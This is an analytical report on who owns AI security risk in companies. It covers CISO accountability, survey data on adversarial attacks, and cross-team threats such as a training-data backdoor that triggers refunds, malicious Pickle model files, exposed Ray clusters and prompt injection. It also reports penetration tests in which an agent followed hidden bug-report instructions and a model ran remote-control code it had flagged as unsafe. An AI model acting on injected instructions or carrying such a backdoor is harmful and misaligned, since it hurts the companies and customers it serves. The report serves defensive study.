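CISOs and their advisers often complain that CISOs can be held accountable for AI risks they don't fully control. One respondent told SANS that the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore." TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that companies could blame CISOs for incidents they can't prevent. *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026) argues that companies must align responsibility and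 authority across all the teams that manage risk. The consultancy Echelon Cyber points out that no CISO has sole authority over matters such as how the company obtains and audits training data, and that most have no say when it buys AI tools.

These people have a stake in the argument, since Erwin is CISO at the cloud company Fastly and Echelon sells advice on risk. Some survey evidence supports them, though indirectly. Echelon cites Splunk's finding that 79 per cent of CISOs thought their roles had grown beyond their mandates and resources. The security vendor Aikido asked who would ultimately be held accountable if a flaw in AI-generated code caused an incident, and 53 per cent of respondents included the security team. But respondents could choose several answers, and the question was about code written by a model rather than attacks on a model.

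CISOs already answer for things they don't fully control, such as employees' weak passwords and bugs in developers' code. With ordinary software, a CISO can usually require staff to install a patch and then check that they did. But a weakness in a model may have no patch, and the CISO may depend on the machine learning team even to find out whether retraining helped. A CISO who is accountable for a model therefore needs more authority over other people's work than one who is accountable for a server.

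Without that authority, CISOs depend on senior leaders to settle disagreements in their favour. In IANS and Artico's separate *CISO Perspectives on AI Risk*, described by Security Today (2026), 80 per cent of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years rated senior leadership's understanding of it as fair or good, compared with 48 per cent of pessimists. Leaders who understand the risk may well make the job easier, but CISOs who are optimistic in general might also rate their leaders more highly.

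Gartner's *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs* advises CISOs to influence AI governance but resist sole responsibility for it. The consulting firm Deloitte likewise describes their role as helping the company see risks across its departments, contain them and intervene, without owning every risk. This is good advice for a CISO who has no power over models, but it works for the company only if another executive accepts the remaining responsibility. Otherwise, executives could repeat the problem that Mink and colleagues found among machine learning staff, who left security to coworkers without checking that they had taken it on.

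### Why the figures do not show a trend since 2020

In interviews that Siva Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, six of 28 organizations, or 21 per cent, were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning. In 2026, 65 per cent of very large companies had a head of AI security. These figures do not establish a threefold improvement, because the earlier one concerned attacks on models, while the later one counts a job title whose holder may work mostly on rules for chatbots.

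The studies also questioned different groups. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff, whereas IANS and Artico surveyed only CISOs, who may know less than a developer about what protects a given model. It is also hard to compare the large majority of organizations that lacked tools for securing models in 2020 with the 71 per cent that had not tested their AI systems in 2026, because a company can own a tool and never use it, or test a model thoroughly by hand.

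Measuring a trend requires asking comparable people the same question in different years. SANS comes closest, because it repeated several of its questions from 2025. The share of security teams with a role in AI governance rose from 68 to 76 per cent in a year, while the share of organizations with a formal AI risk programme went from 35 to 36 per cent. On those figures, companies gave security teams more responsibility without building much to support it. But the figures cover only one year, the respondents may have been different people, and a formal AI risk programme may not include any defence against poisoning or evasion.

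## Whether companies have been right to give these attacks low priority

The lack of people responsible for securing models, and of tests for attacks, matters only if the attacks are likely or damaging enough to justify the effort of defending against them. Security budgets are limited, and a criminal who can make money by sending an accounts clerk a fake invoice has little reason to study the company's models. The teams that left their models undefended may therefore have made the right choice, even if few of them considered it carefully.

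Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made an influential case for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The gradient in the title shows an attacker how each small change to an input would affect the model's error. The team included staff at Meta and the security company Norton. They start from the economic premise that attackers choose the cheapest method that works and defenders should spend their money on the most likely attacks. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked on Twitter in July 2022 why anyone should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

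Warnings about these attacks had also been wrong before. In 2020 Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also said in their conference slides that they had found no real incident that stemmed from gradient calculations.

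### How attackers get past real systems

This work included the study of a phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The researchers examined about half of the 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022, and most were just unfamiliar, such as pages with a new logo. Of the 100 that could be adversarial examples, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped the image and 16 left out the name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

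Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how the attackers made these pages, since only the attackers know. The analysts also saw only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, and a skilled attacker would want a page to be classified as harmless with high confidence. The study therefore shows that crude evasion happens, but not that skilled evasion is rare.

Facebook's defences against spam help explain why crude methods are popular. A spammer who wants to post a forbidden image has to get past checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, before a model examines the image. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which check caught them, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The first check would stop most attacks that rely on sending thousands of test images in a short time.

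A 2021 competition gives some idea of how much effort skilled evasion takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors would pass them. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers usually judge an attack's efficiency by its number of queries, and by that measure the first team did best. But that team had two people and finished on the last of the 42 days, while the third-place team was one person who finished on day 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how others did, so the difference in labour was probably smaller than the difference in finishing dates. Still, a criminal would probably prefer the third-place method. The result is also a warning, because one person with no access to the detectors' code beat all seven in under two weeks.

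Much of the research did little to help companies judge the cost of these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63 per cent ran tests on images, and only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

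### Attacks that practitioners have met

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Kathrin Grosse, Lukas Bieringer and their colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17 per cent) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. When asked to describe the worst case, only five of the 24 described an attack on a model. Two of the five reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. A third described users spamming a system to improve their job searches. The other two described poisoning, and in one of these cases, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The remaining 19 people described data breaches, stolen computing power and similar incidents, or gave too little detail to classify.

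These figures support the objection, but they probably miss some attacks. Each person described only one incident, although eight had experienced more than four. Up to a quarter of the respondents were academics without industry experience, who had less opportunity to encounter an attack.

The researchers also asked about the most pressing security challenges before mentioning any particular attack. Answers mentioned data 52 times, often vaguely, ordinary security 35 times, and attacks on models 21 times. When the survey then described each attack, people who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data, which is a good reason if true. Others had worse reasons. One respondent dismissed evasion because the company used multi-factor log-ins, access controls and encryption, none of which stops a customer from submitting a misleading input. Five respondents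 confused evasion with tampering with training data.

The 40 survey respondents who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning rated every real attack as more relevant than the other 99 did. This suggests that low concern did not come mainly from good judgement, since people who had studied the attacks would then have been at least as relaxed as everyone else. The two groups' ratings of a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model, did not differ significantly, so the trained group was not just more worried about everything.

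Training may not have caused the difference, since people who already worry about attacks are more likely to take a course. The trained group had encountered about as many circumventions as the others. Their organizations used an average of 3.5 out of 7 security measures, compared with 2.7 for the others. It is unclear how strong this result is, because the paper gives a p-value of 0.0024 in its text and 0.05 in its appendix.

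### How much outsiders can reach

Published attacks often assume that an attacker can see a model's parameters, alter a large share of its training data or send it thousands of queries. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners to find out how often companies allow such access. About 72 per cent said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 76 per cent said that outsiders had no access to the model's parameters. Only 4 per cent let outsiders both see the parameters and submit inputs, which the most powerful evasion attacks require. A quarter gave outsiders no access at all, while a third let them submit inputs and see the outputs.

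The researchers compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published attacks need.

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of models | Evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
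| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume too much access, because few companies set their query limit at the number most attacks need. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries can also be tried on any model that allows more, and about 24 per cent of the models allowed more. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 29 and 44 per cent. But an attack may fail even with enough queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested query-based attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than in earlier papers, some of which had reported success rates above 95 per cent.

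*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers models that look for intruders in network traffic. Attackers can't normally query these models or see their gradients, so the paper argues that most defences against gradient attacks have large downsides and little benefit. It still treats simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as a practical threat.

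The access figures understate how exposed training data is. Among respondents who kept their finished dataset closed, 47 per cent used no public data, but about 17 per cent took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker could tamper with public data before a company collects it. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which may already contain a backdoor. Even a small share of public data may be unsafe, given the 2025 finding that roughly the same number of poisoned examples works on language models of very different sizes.

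Limited access also does not show that companies had weighed the risk. Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had. They suggest that the application or business model may determine access instead. Many companies may have been fairly safe simply because their products did not need public access.

### What a hardened model has to save

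In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris turn the economic argument into a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy that engineers give up to make it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better when

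*z* < *pA*

If a model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, a robust version is worthwhile only if its accuracy stays above 94.05 per cent. Robust training lowered the accuracy of the image classifier that Lohn and Hoffman describe from 79 to 62 per cent, which would have been worthwhile only if more than a fifth of its inputs were attacks. Robust training can also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, which the formula leaves out.

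Errors rarely cost the same, though. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may move the money abroad. If an ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ, the same reasoning gives

*c*ₐ / *c*ₙ > (1 − *p*)*z* / (*p*(*A* − *z*))

In a hypothetical example, one input in 1,000 is an attack, the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and the robust model is 93 per cent accurate. The robust model is better if an attack does more than about 21 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That seems plausible for a bank but unlikely for an app that sorts holiday photos.

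Raff and colleagues advise most companies against using robust models. They argue partly that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but in their own formula the benefit, *pA* − *z*, grows with accuracy. A bigger problem is that their advice depends on *p*, which they set largely by judgement. They put it at about zero for poisoning, and their case studies leave out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay. A company would presumably want to prevent such an attack whether or not it was done by hand.

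They argue against one expensive defence but recommend cheaper protections around the model, such as making users register with a credit card, adding rules written by people, and attaching digital signatures to training data so that any later change can be detected. Their argument therefore does not justify a company having no defences.

### Attacks that nobody would notice

The case for giving these attacks low priority relies heavily on how few of them companies report. This evidence is weaker if companies would fail to notice many attacks. The following invented figures illustrate the effect.

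Suppose a bank could harden its fraud detector at a cost of $100,000 a year in lost accuracy, and a successful attack would cost it $2 million. The defence is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than 5 percentage points (100,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.05). If the defence would stop only half of all attacks, the chance without it would have to be above 10 per cent.

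The bank has gone a year without detecting an attack, so its managers assume that the chance of one is well below 5 per cent. The table shows how likely the bank would be to detect no attacks in a year if its monitoring caught one attack in fifty, and if it caught nine in ten.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Quiet year, 1 in 50 detected | Quiet year, 9 in 10 detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.98% | 99.1% |
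| 5% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 82% |

A company with poor monitoring will almost certainly detect no attacks in a given year, whether or not a defence would be worth its cost. Suppose a manager starts out thinking that a 1 per cent and a 20 per cent annual chance of attack are equally plausible. After ten years with no detected attacks, the manager should still give the higher figure a probability of 49 per cent if monitoring was poor, but only about 13 per cent if it was good.

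A bank that missed an attack would often still notice a $2 million loss from fraud, but it might blame an ordinary error. The respondents who reported problems with autonomous vehicles could not tell attacks from ordinary errors. Copying a model or extracting private training data may cause no visible loss.

Detection rates are unknown, but there is little reason to think they are high. None of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers were spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers considered them uninformative and left them out of the analysis.

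Poor detection doesn't prove that attacks are common. The possibility that a company has missed attacks justifies looking for them, but not buying an expensive defence. Raff and colleagues recommend that staff carefully check a random sample of a model's predictions, which gives an upper limit on *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks. If staff check 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one input in 1,000 is an attack, provided that they would recognize one. This works less well for rare, targeted attacks. To rule out a rate of 50 malicious messages in a million with the same confidence, staff would have to check about 60,000.

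### When an attacker only has to write

Most of this evidence concerns models that classify or predict. Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and Raff and colleagues' table of attack ratings has no entry for prompt injection.

Language models are much easier for attackers to reach, because anyone who can send an email or publish a webpage may be able to attack one by prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need an account, a gradient or thousands of queries, and can write the instructions in ordinary English. Apruzzese and colleagues expect real attackers to choose methods that take little effort, and prompt injection is one. The same reasoning that made it reasonable to ignore invisible pixel changes is therefore a reason to take prompt injection seriously.

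Attacks can also do more harm when they target agents. A misled assistant that only writes summaries may misinform somebody, but one that can send messages or approve payments can do direct damage. If the possible loss in the bank example rose from $2 million to $10 million, the defence would be worth its cost once the yearly chance of that loss reached 1 per cent.

Security leaders seem to have become more concerned. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (October 2026) surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems as one of their biggest gaps in preparedness, ahead of threats to cloud services (40 per cent), breaches at third parties (34 per cent) and ransomware (33 per cent). In the previous year's survey, cloud threats came first, at 33 per cent, and attacks on AI were not among the top four. Concern may have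 grown, or PwC may not have offered the option before. The figures for cloud services and third parties also rose by seven points each, so respondents may have been choosing more answers.

The survey measures how prepared leaders feel, not how often attackers target their companies. PwC also sells security advice, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. Even so, the finding weakens the claim that companies have considered these attacks and are content with their defences. It also contrasts with O'Reilly's September survey, in which only 11 per cent of security staff worried about prompt injection. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but some leaders may also worry about attacks on AI without having a particular one in mind.

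PwC's survey, like SANS's, mixes attacks on AI systems with attacks that criminals carry out with AI. The "AI-enabled attacks" that leaders feel least prepared for are autonomous botnets (53 per cent), adversarial attacks (52 per cent) and data poisoning (52 per cent). A botnet, a network of hijacked computers, may well use AI, but data poisoning doesn't require it. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the 52 per cent for adversarial attacks as the biggest preparedness gap overall, although PwC's figure for attacks on AI systems is 50 per cent and comes from a separate list.

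The distinction affects what a company should buy. The attack scenarios that most worried organizations in PwC's *Irish firms weigh up risks posed by AI* (2026) were AI-powered malware (62 per cent), AI-powered attacks on suppliers (56 per cent) and social engineering with deepfakes (48 per cent). Even a company that doesn't use AI could suffer any of these. Better email filtering or staff training might help against them, but neither would stop someone from copying a company's fraud model.

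### Which models can wait

Low priority is reasonable for a model that forecasts demand for spare parts from the company's own records and shows the results only to staff. Outsiders can't query it or alter its data, and they would gain little if they could. The company should still control who can change the records, and should check a sample of them, because insiders have sabotaged training data.

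Companies can also reasonably leave a public model unhardened if its mistakes do little harm, as in the photo app. Limits on queries and a way to withdraw the model would probably be enough.

Filters for spam, phishing, fraud and malware are different because they face attackers every day. Their owners can reasonably ignore the more elaborate research attacks, but they need to monitor for crude ones and add other checks around the model, as Facebook does. Some also need a hardened model. Raff and colleagues report that the antivirus product Cylance could be fooled by adding harmless-looking text to malicious files. The company couldn't rely on restricting access, because anyone could buy the product and take it apart to find out which text worked. Raff and colleagues therefore consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences.

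The objection is weakest for language models that process text from outsiders and can also read private data or take actions. Even there, a company may not need to make the model itself resistant to attack, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. When an outcome has to be right every time, PwC recommends first passing the agent's output through a control that the agent can't influence, such as human approval.

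A model can move from one group to another without anyone retraining it. If the company lets a customer chatbot consult the spare-parts forecast, outsiders can query a model that its engineers had good reason to leave undefended. The machine learning team may know about the new connection and the security team may know who would exploit it, but the company needs both facts to see that its earlier decision no longer holds.

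## Threats that fall between the teams

Suppose a company builds a customer-support agent that answers messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. A data team collects past conversations, and a model team fine-tunes a language model on them. A platform team runs the servers and connects the model to the order and payment systems. The security team protects all of this and everything else the company runs. All four teams can do their usual jobs well and still miss an attack, because noticing it may require combining facts that different teams hold.

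### A backdoor from collection to refund

The company has few conversations of its own, so the data team adds a public collection that anyone can contribute to. An attacker has already put a few hundred conversations into it. In each one, the customer uses an odd phrase and the support agent grants a refund without checking the order.

Only the data team handles individual conversations as they arrive, and it could delete the poisoned ones. But its job is to remove duplicates, damaged records and private details, and the poisoned conversations appear to contain none of these. The data team may not know that the new agent will be able to issue refunds. "We also don't know what other teams are doing," one engineer told Mink and colleagues. The security team has a record of the download, but the file looks like any other text file from a permitted website.

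During training, the model team could search for unusual phrases, or train a second model without the public conversations and compare the two. But the team's job is to improve the agent's answers, and it tests the agent on conversations that don't contain the phrase.

The model team would also have trouble finding a dependable defence. Mink and colleagues explain that many early defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Later ones come with mathematical guarantees. One kind gives the number of poisoned examples an attacker would need in order to change the model's error on test data. A backdoor can leave that error almost unchanged, so a model could meet the guarantee and still contain a working backdoor.

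Once the agent is in use, the attacker types the phrase and collects a refund. The platform team sees a valid request from the agent to the payment system, and the security team sees a customer using an ordinary account. Someone in finance may notice weeks later that refunds have risen, but would probably suspect dishonest customers. A full response would need all four teams, and nobody is responsible for connecting the refunds to the training data.

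Team structure explains part of this failure. Someone who knew both where the data came from and what the agent could do might have rejected the public conversations, or made the payment system check every refund against a returned order. That check would work whatever caused the model to request the refund. But a single team that used the same data would still have had no reliable way to find the backdoor in the finished model.

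### Model files that run code

The refund backdoor is invented, but security researchers have documented several other threats that cross team boundaries. One comes from the way engineers share models. Pickle, a widely used format for saving Python objects, stores instructions for rebuilding a model, and those instructions can import and run other code. An attacker who adds a malicious instruction can take over a computer as soon as an engineer loads the file.

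In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious Pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Hugging Face's scanner, which checks uploads against a list of dangerous functions, had not flagged the files as unsafe. They had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner. A ReversingLabs researcher thought the files looked more like a trial of a new method than a real campaign, so the case shows that such files can get past a scanner, but not that they harmed a company.

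Pickle remains common even though safer formats exist. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 (9.3 per cent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of Pickle models were still rising, and that developers who converted a model to a safer format often left the old file beside the new one.

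Nearly all these files are probably harmless, which makes the dangerous ones harder to deal with. Hugging Face's scanner labelled only 21 of 8,859 files unsafe, and Qin and colleagues appear to count those 21 as false alarms. In their tests, the same scanner wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, and another scanner flagged almost all of them. A function that looks suspicious to a security analyst may be a normal part of rebuilding a model. The machine learning team could often tell whether it is, but they may never see the warning.

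Engineers can instead use a restricted loader, which refuses any function not on an approved list. The loader presented in *PickleBall* failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. A machine learning engineer with a deadline may well switch off a tool that rejects one in five harmless models.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner that traces a file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then determines what each is for. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged about seven of 959 harmless ones (0.7 per cent). That is a large improvement, but the researchers assembled the test themselves, and an attacker who studied the scanner might be able to evade it.

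Companies can already protect many models adequately by storing them in formats such as Safetensors, which hold data but no executable code. A company could require these formats, so the gap is mostly organizational. The security team has to know that a model can contain a program, and the model team has to convert its files. If a model needs Pickle to load correctly, part of the problem is still technical.

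A safe model format doesn't protect an engineer who runs other files from the same source. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026) described a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that came with a script for infecting Windows computers with information-stealing malware. The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, although HiddenLayer thought someone had probably inflated the figure. The ordinary security rule against running unknown scripts would have helped more here than any rule about model formats.

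### Computing clusters open to the internet

Ray is an open-source framework that divides machine learning work among a cluster of computers. For years, anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over a network could run code on it without logging in. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this as a flaw but marks it as disputed.

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, responded two days after the entry appeared. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) calls the lack of a log-in "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, so Anyscale argued that protection had to come from a closed network around the cluster. It feared that users would rely too much on a built-in log-in, though it promised to add one. Anyscale accepted that four other problems reported at the same time were bugs,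 and had fixed them.

The argument is reasonable as long as somebody restricts access to the network. Ray's *Security* assigns that duty to "platform providers" and tells developers to run only code they trust. In a company, a data scientist may install Ray and assume that the platform team has isolated it, while the platform team doesn't know Ray is installed. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) notes that Ray is hard to find because engineers often install it as a Python package rather than as a conventional business application.

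MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the first known campaign against exposed Ray clusters from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists targets in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* reported that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months. According to SC Magazine's *Flaw in Ray AI framework potentially leaks sensitive data of workloads*, Oligo's researchers also thought that many development teams had ignored the flaw because Anyscale disputed it. The dispute may explain why some clusters stayed open, but not the earliest break-ins, which began about two months before the flaw had a public entry.

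A second campaign was even more likely to go unnoticed by both teams. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who mined cryptocurrency on other people's clusters. They limited themselves to about 60 per cent of the processors and gave their programs names that resembled system services. Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while the mining program was using them, so a machine learning engineer would have seen spare capacity. The mining traffic was encrypted and resembled ordinary web traffic, so a security analyst might not have noticed it either. Comparing Ray's figures with the hardware's own would have revealed the theft, but someone would have needed a reason to check.

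Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes decoys set up to attract attackers, and the researchers confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or already under attackers' control. Both researchers work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks.

Companies could have prevented this attack by closing the network. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* adds that its own hosted clusters already required authentication. The gap was therefore organizational, though partly between Ray's maker and its users. Many of the exposed servers belonged to startups and research labs, where one person may well have been both the developer and the platform provider. A single busy engineer can make this mistake, although dividing the work between teams makes it easier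 to make.

Ray now depends less on users remembering to secure it. Version 2.52 offered an optional log-in using a shared secret called a token. According to *Ray token authentication*, in Ray's development documentation, the log-in is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. A secure default helps even when the people who install Ray never speak to the people who run the network.

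On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were exploiting a different Ray flaw, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it or stop using the software. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* explains that attackers could exploit this flaw through a web browser, without direct access to Ray. A company that had followed the earlier advice to keep Ray on a closed network might still have been vulnerable if an engineer opened a malicious webpage. But this flaw had a patch, so a security team that knew where Ray was running could fix it in the usual way.

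### From a chat message to a web flaw

Prompt injection can also expose weaknesses that security teams have known about for decades. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the weakness is usually in another part of the application, which trusts the attacker's request because it came from the language model.

A November 2025 report describes a support chatbot that looked up customers' orders. The chatbot never checked whether an order belonged to the person asking. Order numbers followed a predictable pattern and nothing limited how many a visitor could try, so an outsider could collect other customers' email and delivery addresses. In a 2024 case, a researcher got DeepSeek's chatbot to produce text that the chat page treated as code. That code could read the data that kept a user logged in.

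To see how much the choice of model matters, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket website with an AI assistant that could fetch web addresses. Only programs on the same computer, including the assistant, could reach the site's administrative section. They tried four direct attacks through the chat: finding out which services were running, reading private user records, changing or deleting data, and doing so through a page that gave no reply. For a fifth attack, they hid instructions in a concert review and had an innocent user ask about the concert.

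The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, with ten attempts at each attack. They then repeated the tests with stricter instructions that listed the addresses the assistant could fetch and told it to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack. The table shows the combined results for the four direct attacks without the stricter instructions, and the results for the hidden review with and without them.

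| Model | Direct attacks that worked (of 40) | Hidden review, basic instructions (of 10) | Hidden review, stricter instructions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About half of the direct attempts worked (143 of 280), but the same flawed website was safe from these attacks with two of the models and almost defenceless with three others. A model team that switched models to save money could therefore expose a weakness in the platform team's unchanged code.

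Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the stricter instructions made the hidden review more effective against Llama. But they also changed the review to say that the list of permitted addresses had been extended, and the new wording could explain the increase instead. The ten attempts also took place in one conversation, so they were not independent. The researchers deliberately left out the usual safeguards, so the results can't show how many real websites have this flaw.

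The researchers consider checks in the application's own code the most important protection. For instance, the model could supply only a concert's name, and the application would choose the address to fetch. They did not test this design, but it prevents the model from supplying a forbidden address. The platform team could write such a check, and the security team knows why it matters, but the model team may be the only one that knows what the assistant can fetch.

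Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe a hypothetical attack with a delayed effect, like that of the backdoor. A malicious webpage makes a user's AI browser save false information in its memory, such as the wrong account for payments. Days later, the user asks where to send money, and the assistant repeats the false information. A web developer would see one ordinary request to save a memory, and a machine learning engineer would see a model using its memory as designed. Catching the attack would require a check on who asked to save the memory and a model that didn't automatically trust what was saved.

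No team could fully prevent the prompt injection itself. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares seven AI programming tools and finds large differences in their safeguards. Several ask users to approve risky actions, but users can get tired of the requests and approve them without reading them.

Checking who owned the order would have been an adequate defence against the flaw in the order chatbot. Separate teams might each have expected the other to add that check, but there is no evidence that this happened. Missing ownership checks are among the most common flaws on websites, including those without AI, so a single web team could have made the same mistake.

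### Agents with more access than they need

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM researchers tested two commercial products from the inside in 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether companies' stricter coding standards and reviews made such products safer than open-source agents.

One product was an assistant that found and repaired bugs in code stored on GitHub. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, the assistant read it and suggested a repair. The testers had the product's code and an isolated copy to attack, though they thought a determined outsider could have worked out much the same. They found that a person with permission only to file bug reports could hide instructions in a report. The owner would not see them on the page, but the assistant would read them. When a report contradicted the project's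 code, the assistant often relied on the report.

The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of those could start other commands. The testers used this to take over the container, the separate environment in which the assistant ran. The container was poorly isolated, so they could also reach copies of other projects' code.

The other product let customers design their own chatbots and add Python code to them. The testers asked a model to write code that would give them remote control of the system. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. Here too, the container had access to sensitive parts of the company's systems, and it kept files from earlier sessions, which another customer might be able to read.

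The testers then asked the developers what protection they had put in place. The GitHub assistant's team said that owners who tagged a report were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The developers had also relied on the company's cloud infrastructure, which had safely hosted other applications and monitored for unusual behaviour. But the monitoring ignored the agent's actions because they came from a trusted internal service.

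This is the clearest documented case of a threat falling between two groups. The developers trusted monitoring that was suited to programs with a fixed set of functions, but their agent could write and run new code at a stranger's request. Either somebody had to tell the people responsible for monitoring about this difference, or the developers had to know enough about monitoring to see the problem themselves.

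Adequate defences already existed against much of the damage. Eykholt and colleagues recommend strict isolation, minimal permissions and limits on outgoing connections, all of which security staff already use for other software. The remaining difficulty was partly technical, because the companies did not always record the agent's internal steps, and the tools for recording them were still developing.

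Evidence from two unnamed products can't establish how common these failures are. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply ready-made isolated environments that developers can add with a simple command, instead of expecting every developer to become a security expert. A safe design would then depend less on what each team knows.

### Six threats to one support agent

The table applies these cases to the customer-support agent, illustrating what each team might do if it kept to its usual job. A threat counts as covered only if someone is assigned to it, can see the attack and can act.

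| Threat | Data team | Model team | Platform team | Security team | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned conversations plant a backdoor | Could delete them, but checks only quality and privacy | Could retrain, but tests only ordinary questions | Sees valid refund requests | Sees ordinary customer accounts | No |
| A downloaded model file runs hidden code | Not involved | Loads the file, but checks only the model's answers | Runs the computer that loads it | Looks for malware, but not in model files | No |
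| Strangers use the training cluster | Not involved | Assumes the network is closed | Could close it, but doesn't know about the cluster | Scans only the servers on its list | No |
| A customer obtains someone else's order details | Not involved | Tells the model to refuse, but can't guarantee that it will | Could check who owns the order, but trusts the agent | Sees permitted requests from an internal service | No |
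| Hidden text in an attachment triggers a refund | Not involved | Tests typed messages, but not attachments | Could restrict refunds, but gave the agent full access | Sees permitted requests from an internal service | No |
| A thief logs in with an employee's password | Not involved | Not involved | Can restore damaged systems | Notices the unusual log-in and locks the account | Yes |

Only one of the six threats is covered, or about 17 per cent. That figure depends on which threats are listed, since five of the six need knowledge from more than one team. Adding ten ordinary threats that the security team handled well would raise coverage to 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent, without making the agent any safer.

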